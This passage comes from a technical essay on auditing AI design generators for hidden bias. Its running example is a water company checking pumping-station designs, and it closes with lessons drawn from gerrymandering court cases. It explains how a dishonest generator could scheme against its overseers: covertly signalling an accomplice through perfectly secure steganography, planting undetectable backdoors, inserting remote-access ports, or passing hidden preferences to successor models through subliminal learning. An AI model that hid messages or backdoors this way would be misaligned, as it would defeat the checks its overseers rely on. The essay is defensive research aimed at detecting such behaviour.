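A cap on each choice is more useful here than a test of the average, because an average can hide a rare bias. Kalai and colleagues prove their limit for consensus sampling separately for every prompt, so it applies to the five rigged requests as fully as to the other 9,995.

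### Biases hidden by a secret key

The square-root law applies when hiding something changes the distribution of the output, but some methods of hiding leave the distribution unchanged. Suppose the company orders one design for each of 8,000 stations, and an honest generator independently gives each design a port with probability 1/8. A biased generator shares a secret list with an outside accomplice. The list assigns each station a random number from 0 to 7, and the generator includes a port wherever the number is 0.

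To anyone without the list, the ports are scattered exactly as an honest generator would scatter them, so no statistical test can detect the scheme, however many stations the company examines. The generator has not added any ports, but the accomplice knows where every one is and doesn't have to search for them.

The generator's measured influence depends on whether the calculation takes the list as known. Averaged over all possible lists, every set of outcomes has its honest probability, so selection power is zero for every target. Given the list that the generator actually used, the probability of each port that is present rises from 1/8 to 1, which is 3 bits, and the probability of each port's absence rises from 7/8 to 1, which is 0.19 bits. The total over 8,000 stations is about 4,350 bits, and it grows in proportion to the number of stations rather than its square root.

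A generator can use the same idea to send messages. Suppose an honest generator would use two pump suppliers equally often, in random order. A dishonest one encrypts its message into bits that look like coin flips, then picks the first supplier for each 0 and the second for each 1. The suppliers still appear equally often and in seemingly random order, but each design carries one bit to an accomplice who has the key.

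Matching a message to outputs in this way is called a coupling, a joint distribution of two quantities that preserves the distribution of each. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2023 that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), "perfectly secure" means that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between ordinary and message-carrying output is zero. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) reports that Schroeder de Witt's team also showed which couplings carry the most information and tested the approach on the language model GPT-2 and the audio generator WaveRNN.

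The proof assumes that the sender knows the exact distribution of ordinary output and shares a private key with the recipient. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) points out that the key is unnecessary for avoiding detection if the message already looks like random noise, although others might then be able to read it. The distribution is a more serious obstacle for photographs. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) concludes that all practical methods for digital media are imperfect because nobody knows the true distribution of such files. But the software that runs a language model can read the probability of every token, so a dishonest server can know the exact distribution of the model's own text.

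*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the 2023 method sometimes garbles the message and requires heavy computation with a language model's large vocabulary. Ker describes a simpler method, again a form of private search, that doesn't need the probabilities. The sender keeps producing ordinary outputs until one happens to match the message, so sending 20 bits in one output takes about a million attempts.

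Two-sample tests can't detect perfect steganography, but other measures can limit it. If the company fixes the seed, the seed determines which supplier each design uses, so the server can't use its own key to choose suppliers, except within the small margin that replay allows for rounding. Consensus sampling caps the number of bits each answer can carry.

Drawing at random from a pool also reduces what an accomplice can learn if the accomplice sees only the installed design. Suppose honest pools of 100 contain each of two suppliers about 50 times. The generator can send a 0 by submitting a pool with a majority for the first supplier, and a 1 with a majority for the second. Honest pools deviate from an even split by only about four designs on average, so the installed design matches the majority about 54 per cent of the time. Each choice then carries about 1/200 of a bit instead of a full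 bit. If the company instead takes the cheapest design, this protection disappears, because the generator can pick a pool whose cheapest design comes from the supplier it wants to signal.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Someone with a secret key can also hide a backdoor in a trained model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) gives two constructions, the first of which works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the key holder can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature, and then it gives the answer the key holder wants. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

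An inspector who reads the model's code might notice the part that verifies signatures. The second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has the training data and all the weights, but it works only for certain learning methods that use random features. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of forging signatures. An inspector with unlimited computing power could try every key.

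The paper concludes that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Its proofs concern supervised learning, in which a model is trained on labelled examples, and the white-box proof doesn't cover large language models. But a design for the pumping station might well include a small classifier, for example to recognise a burst pipe from sensor readings. The company could test it on millions of genuine readings without triggering a backdoor.

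A proof can help where a larger test doesn't. If the safety specification requires the pressure to stay below the limit for every possible input, a backdoored program that can break the limit has no valid proof, whether or not anyone can find the triggering input. The generator has to supply the proof, so the company doesn't have to find the backdoor. For the construction that tampers with random numbers, the company could also supply those numbers itself and repeat the training.

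### Influence through harmless training data

A pool can affect more than the design the company installs. If the company trains its next generator on the designs that pass the checker, a hidden preference in the old generator may carry over to the new one, even if a reader would notice no trace of it in those designs.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the "teacher", an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue short lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format, and used them to train a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction. The student often came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was reliable for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in the open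 model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. When they adjusted all the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. It did so 87 per cent of the time when they used the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. They reported each method at the training speed that gave the strongest effect, so 87 per cent is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

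*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported the strongest effect with medium-sized add-ons and attributed it to the LoRA method itself. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size and found instead that the effect declined steadily as the add-ons got larger. This is surprising, because engineers often use small add-ons and similar restrictions to stop training from changing unrelated behaviour. Penalties that keep the weights small also strengthened the effect, as did more distinct examples, although repeating the same examples did not. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that restricted training favours simple solutions that include the preference. This seems more convincing than the LoRA explanation, because penalties and extra data act in the same direction.

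*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for how a teacher model can pass a preference to a student through numbers. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and this shift slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, students trained on its numbers no longer acquired the preference. Removing the learned shift from a trained student eliminated more than half of the effect.

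### A shared base model

On this account, the student must start from the same base model as the teacher, because the link between a preference and particular numbers differs from model to model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested this with a skill instead of a preference. A teacher that counted letters in words with 97.6 per cent accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on the answers, though it was still far less accurate than the teacher. A control student trained on the base model's own answers remained at 26.6 per cent. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, reached 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control and 9.8 per cent with no training.

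Two training runs of the same kind of model can differ enough to matter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied 102 small teacher models that preferred dogs. How strongly a teacher preferred dogs explained 73.8 per cent of the variation in its students' rankings for acquiring that preference. When the students came from runs with other random seeds, it explained only 12.2 to 43.8 per cent.

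Using a different base model is a good but incomplete precaution. Feng and colleagues found some weak transfer between model families. In a related method, phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes answers that mention the teacher's preference. The preference can still pass to a different base model, probably because the remaining answers contain subtle hints in their meaning.

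### Selecting the training data

A generator can influence a student without writing its training data. Logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also studied, starts with existing pairs of answers, one marked as better. It calculates how much a biased instruction would increase a model's preference for the better answer in each pair, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. A student trained on these pairs can acquire the bias, even though every pair comes from the original data.

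In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained a student on uniformly random numbers, with no teacher. Leaving chosen numbers out of the calculation that updates the student was enough to change its stated favourite animal. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model. A generator that deletes some of its honest designs might be able to influence a student in a similar way, though nobody has tested this with designs.

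### Protecting the next generator

Reading the training data or filtering out suspicious words does little to prevent subliminal learning, and the usual restrictions on training can make it worse. Capping the influence on each choice is also weak protection, because influence can add up across many choices. If consensus sampling allows 4.1 bits per answer, 10,000 training examples could carry about 41,000 bits.

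Statistical tests are more promising here than against perfect steganography, because the hidden instruction does change how often the teacher writes each number. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, which approximately reconstructs the teacher's instruction from its output. It worked even on data that had almost no effect on the students. It may be less useful when a teacher's bias comes from training, because there is then no instruction to recover. An ordinary two-sample test could also flag the data, but a company that found only a slight excess of certain numbers might well dismiss it as harmless.

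The company can also test the student after training. Feng and colleagues recommend asking both direct and everyday questions, because many of their students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal in short stories and other answers. *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors can also pass to students, and these questions would reveal a backdoor only if they happened to trigger it.

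## Choosing a reference generator

The water company has no perfect reference generator, so it has to pick an imperfect one, perhaps an older AI model or its own engineers. Every figure in bits and every p-value depends on that choice. A poor choice can make an unbiased generator look biased, or hide a real bias.

### Differences in ability

Suppose the reference is a two-year-old model and the new generator is much better at engineering. Its designs are cheaper and use less electricity, so a two-sample test with enough samples will flag it even if it is honest.

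A generator's ability can also change how often its designs have a port. Suppose one in eight reference designs is cheap to run, and 30 per cent of those have a port, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Overall, 12.5 per cent of reference designs have a port. Three quarters of the new generator's designs are cheap to run, and ports are as common within each group as before. Overall, 25 per cent of its designs have a port, and this doubling looks like one bit of selection power in favour of ports.

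The company can correct for this by matching on quality, comparing cheap designs only with cheap ones and expensive designs only with expensive ones. In this example, matching removes the difference. If the new generator instead put a port into half of its cheap designs, its overall share would be 40 per cent. Reweighting the reference to the same mix of costs would give 25 per cent, so a difference of 0.68 bits would remain.

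Matching works only if the reference generator produces some designs as good as the new generator's. If every new design is cheaper than anything the old model can produce, the company has nothing to compare them with. The score also has to capture every relevant aspect of quality. If the new designs are more reliable as well as cheaper, matching on cost doesn't remove the difference in reliability.

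A less obvious assumption is that the old model's limits also apply to the new one. The old model may rely on ports for its cheap designs because remote control saves site visits and it has few other ways to cut costs. A more capable model might have many. If the new generator can write cheap designs without ports but deletes most of them, the share of its cheap designs with ports can still be 30 per cent, and matching won't reveal the bias.

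Another remedy is to test only features that don't affect quality, such as the choice between two sensor suppliers with the same price and specifications. Greater ability can't explain a preference for one of them, provided they really are equivalent. But honest models have arbitrary habits too, as the resale audits based on favourite numbers and colours showed. The company therefore needs several trusted models to learn how much honest generators vary. If the trusted models choose the first supplier between 30 and 60 per cent of the time, a candidate that chooses it 55 per cent of the time is unremarkable. This remedy also can't be used for ports, because a port affects the running cost.

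The company could avoid differences in ability by comparing the generator with itself. It could send the same request twice, once with a note that contractors will remove all network equipment before the station opens. A generator that includes ports to gain later access would have less reason to include them in the version with the note. But an honest generator might also leave them out, and one that adds ports out of habit might include them in both versions.

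### Shared biases

A reference that resembles the generator more closely reduces the problem of ability but is more likely to have the same bias. Suppose both models learned from public code in which remote ports are common, and both put one into one design in eight. Careful engineers would do so in one design in 64. If Q* is the distribution of the engineers' designs, then

log₂ (P(T)/Q\*(T)) = log₂ (P(T)/Q(T)) + log₂ (Q(T)/Q\*(T)).

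The first term on the right is the selection power that the company measures, and the second is the bias of the reference. Here the first is zero and the second is 3 bits, so the company detects no influence. A larger sample doesn't help, because the two models have the same share of ports. A cap on influence has the same weakness, since a 1-bit cap relative to this reference allows 4 bits relative to the engineers.

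A reference can share a generator's hidden preference because the two were trained on the same data. It could also inherit the preference if its developer trained it on the generator's output, as in the subliminal learning experiments. Adding more models to a consensus procedure doesn't help if they all learned from the same code.

When a particular feature is suspected, a small sample of designs written by people can be used to check the reference. If the company's engineers write 40 designs and would include a port one time in 64, there is an 87 per cent chance that at most one design has a port. If they would include one time in eight, that chance is 3 per cent. Forty designs are far too few to search for an unknown bias. Engineers who learned from the same public code as the models may also have the same habits.

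### References that imitate people

People write too slowly to supply thousands of pools, so the company might train a model to imitate its engineers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution, so the natural alternative is to learn one from human behaviour. The essay warns that the unlikely outputs of such a model may not be human-like at all. A commenter thought a bigger danger was that the human data itself might be unsafe.

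Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine the first problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They consider a common way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Because the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, developers add a penalty for departing from a base model that only predicts text, proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from that model.

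*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability for output y, R(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the engineers would never write a certain backdoor, a perfect copy of them gives it a probability of zero, and no reward can raise that. But suppose the imitation gives it a probability of one in a million. If all other designs earn the same reward and the backdoored design earns 10β more, the formula multiplies its odds by about 22,000, and the fine-tuned model writes the backdoor about 2 per cent of the time.

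Ordinary training does little to remove such small probabilities. It keeps the divergence of the engineers from the imitation low, which mainly penalises the imitation for missing things that engineers do. If 1 per cent of an imitation's designs are ones no engineer would write, and it otherwise copies the engineers perfectly, this divergence is only 0.014 bits. The reverse divergence, of the imitation from the engineers, is infinite. Measured against this imitation, an identical generator would show no selection power, even though the engineers would never produce 1 per cent of its designs.

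Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal learner has the same problem. Their imitator considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator, the person it learns from, and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the engineers' past behaviour, and pick an event that has never happened, such as the first request for a new type of pump.
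2. Write a second program that behaves the same way until that event and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward. This takes some number of extra bits, Δ.
3. Both programs made the same predictions about everything that has happened so far, so no past data can favour one over the other.
4. The imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight once the event occurs.

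Switching to that behaviour then requires at most about Δ bits of divergence, and the same reasoning limits the max-divergence. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, Δ is small, and a cap that sounds strict may not prevent the switch. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

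They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive a separate program rated the student's replies. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) over the whole conversation.

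With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent.

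A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. This is their judgement, as they did not inspect the training data. The theory also concerns an ideal learner that nobody can run, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to the proof. Still, the experiment supports the claim that matters to an auditor, that a simple, unhuman behaviour can have only a small divergence from a learned reference.

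Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator (here, the engineers) and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give a design probabilities of 2 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it hands the choice to a person. As long as the true model of the engineers is in the set, the imitator never gives a design more probability than they do, so a cap relative to the imitator also holds relative to the engineers.

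The company's measurement would then overstate selection power instead of understating it. But the exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open question. They are reluctant to rely on a few separately trained models where mistakes could be catastrophic, because those models might all miss the same possibility.

### Objective baselines and stated counterfactuals

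Even if the company knew every candidate reference perfectly, it would still have to decide which one represents unbiased proposing. Suppose a quarter of the generator's designs have a port.

| Reference | Share of designs with a port | Selection power for ports |
|---|---|---|
| The company's engineers | 12.5% | 1 bit |
| An older AI model | 25% | 0 bits |
| A uniform draw from all passing programs | 50% | −1 bit |

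All three figures are correct. They answer different questions about what the company would have installed if it had not used this generator.

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline for measuring optimisation can be objective. A baseline is most plausibly objective when the situation supplies the probabilities, as when a fair lottery chooses among eight suppliers. Critics reply that such cases are rare, and that a measure without an explicit baseline usually has an implicit one. Counting outcomes, for example, treats them all as equally likely.

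The critics seem right that there is no objective reference for candidate generators. Even a uniform draw from all passing programs depends on what counts as a separate program, and calling the draw objective hides that choice. With a stated counterfactual, such as "the design that our engineers would have supplied under the same brief", others can at least see what to dispute.

### Random maps of Pennsylvania

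Courts have already dealt with such disputes over electoral maps. American states are divided into districts that each elect one member of the House of Representatives. Whoever draws the map can favour a party by packing the other party's voters into a few districts, a practice known as gerrymandering. Here the mapmaker is the generator, the legal requirements are the checker, and the reference is a set of maps that an algorithm draws without regard to party.

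In Pennsylvania in 2012, Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats with 48.8 per cent of the vote, while Democrats won five with 50.2 per cent. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) points out that this doesn't prove that the map was manipulated. Democratic voters often live close together in cities, so even a neutral map can put them at a disadvantage. The right comparison is therefore with other valid maps of the same state.

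Nobody knows how to draw such maps truly at random. The usual method is a random walk that starts from an existing map and repeatedly moves one precinct, a small voting area, across a district boundary if the result is still valid. The walk has to run until its current map no longer depends on the starting map, and nobody knows how long that takes. According to *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020), the collection of maps may have regions with so few connections between them that a walk rarely crosses from one to another. After 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion), several of Pennsylvania's districts were still roughly where they began.

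Chikina and colleagues found a test that works anyway. Its null hypothesis is that the official map is a uniform random draw from all valid maps. If the official map is among the most extreme fraction ε of maps on a walk that starts from it, the p-value is √(2ε).

The proof is easiest for a map that is the single most extreme of the k + 1 maps on its walk. Call the probability of this p. The walk is reversible, meaning that it looks the same statistically in both directions, so we can treat any map on it as the start of two shorter walks, one forwards and one backwards. The probability that the map is the most extreme on both is, on average, at least p². Summing over all k + 1 positions gives at least (k + 1)p². But only one map can be the most extreme, so the sum is at most 1, and p is at most 1/√(k + 1). For a walk of a trillion steps, this bound is about one in a million. A trillion independent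 random maps would give much stronger evidence, but they aren't available.

The researchers required districts to be contiguous, have no holes, and differ in population by less than 2 per cent. They also tried four rules against contorted shapes, and set each limit slightly looser than the official map's value. This is a form of matching on quality, since the comparison maps could be about as contorted as the official one. They scored each map by how much the Democratic share varied between districts and, separately, by the gap between the median and the average Democratic share.

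| Rule on shape | p-value, variation | p-value, median and average |
|---|---|---|
| Total perimeter | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Sum of the districts' contortion scores | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Sum of squared contortion scores | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Worst district's contortion score | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 2,700 |

For a walk of 2⁴⁰ steps, the lowest p-value the formula allows is about one in 740,000. The smallest p-value is slightly lower than that, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The agreement across the rules and the choice of scores are both more persuasive than any single figure. Both scores are standard, and the second dates from the nineteenth century, so nobody could have invented it to condemn this map.

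A tiny p-value doesn't measure how biased the map is. In most of the runs, the walk soon stopped reaching maps as extreme as the official one, so four times as many steps would have halved the p-value without changing the map. The test also can't estimate how many seats each party should expect. In *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019) developed versions of the test that measure how unusual a map is separately from how strong the evidence is. They report that one of them used these methods successfully in court cases in Pennsylvania and North Carolina. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025) cites a 2018 ruling that Pennsylvania's map was an unconstitutional gerrymander.

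The water company could try the same walk on a control program by making small random edits that still pass the checker. But random edits usually make a program worse, so almost any good program would be an outlier, and the problem of ability would return. Electoral maps suit the method better because their rules mostly set minimum standards.

### Alabama's race-neutral benchmark

Alabama tried to defend its districting map with a comparison of this kind. One of the map's seven districts had a black majority, and challengers argued that the map violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act by giving black voters less opportunity to elect their candidates. The state proposed a "race-neutral benchmark", in which a computer would draw many maps without considering race. A state would not be liable if its map had about as many majority-black districts as the average or median of those maps. One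 expert had produced two million maps of Alabama and a second had produced 30,000, and none contained two majority-black districts.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the proposal in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023). Its main legal reason was that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act concerns discriminatory effects in light of all the circumstances, so a map isn't necessarily lawful because it resembles maps drawn without regard to race. Similarly, a design that resembles honest ones can still be insecure, for example because it has a default password that honest engineers also forget to change.

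The court also found fault with the maps. The two million used 2010 census data instead of 2020 data, and both sets left out some of the usual criteria, such as keeping communities of interest together. The expert behind the larger set testified that with the right census data, her algorithms found thousands of plans with two majority-black districts. Even with better maps, someone would have to choose and rank the criteria. Compactness alone has dozens of competing measures, and different choices can produce different benchmarks. The court declined to judge "a contest of computers when there is no reliable way to determine who wins".

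The court made a weaker argument when it called two million maps "not many maps at all" because the number of possible maps is at least in the trillion trillions. The precision of a random sample depends on the sample's size, however large the population. If two million independent draws from the right distribution contain no map of a certain kind, the share of such maps is almost certainly below one in 600,000. But the sample can't show that no such map exists, or that the algorithm drew from the right distribution.

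The main U.S. Supreme Court dissent raised the opposite concern, asking, "Diluted relative to what benchmark?" It argued that any claim of vote dilution needs a baseline and that the law requires a race-neutral one. The U.S. Department of Justice, which supported the challengers, argued that computer simulations are neither necessary nor sufficient to establish a violation. The majority did not rule out algorithmic evidence but advised courts to be cautious about treating it as all but decisive.

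### Which rules to include, and who writes them

A reference generator has to follow every legitimate rule that the real generator followed, or the effects of following those rules can look like bias. Pennsylvania's official map split fewer rural counties than one of the maps from the random walk, and a mapmaker trying to preserve counties would draw a map that differs from that reference even without bias. If the water company tells its generator to reuse the station's existing pumps, the reference generator needs the same instruction.

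But a rule can also build the bias into the reference. Alabama's guidelines encouraged mapmakers to preserve the cores of existing districts, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a state defend a discriminatory map by showing that it resembled an earlier discriminatory one. If designs for the pumping station had to work with the current remote-management system, every reference design would include a port. The generator could then put a port in every one of its own designs without any measurable influence.

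The generator and its developer should therefore not write the rules for the reference. An auditor should not write them after seeing the designs either, because the auditor could then pick whichever reference produces the desired verdict. An auditor, like the designers of elliptic curves, can usually give a plausible reason for each of many choices. Chikina and colleagues partly addressed this problem by publishing the results for all four rules on shape.

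### What to state before testing

Before it looks at the generator's designs, the company should put the following in writing.

| Statement | Example for the pumping station |
|---|---|
| The counterfactual | What our engineers would have submitted under the same brief and the same checker |
| The rules, their author and their date | Pressure and reservoir limits and reuse of existing pumps, written by the safety team before the order |
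| The source of the reference designs | A model trained on 3,000 of our engineers' designs, checked against 40 new ones |
| What it shares with the generator | A different base model, but much of the same public code |
| How the test allows for ability | Comparison within bands of running cost, leaving out bands with fewer than 50 reference designs |
| Where the reference is unreliable | Requests for pump types that appear in none of the 3,000 designs |
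| The features, the statistic and the false-alarm rate | Ports and sensor suppliers, counted among winning designs, at 5 per cent overall |
| Other references | An older AI model, with its results published as well |

The company should also report what share of the generator's designs fell outside the comparison, because a generator could put its ports into those designs. If the company later tries more references, it should report all of them, because each extra test raises the risk of a false alarm.
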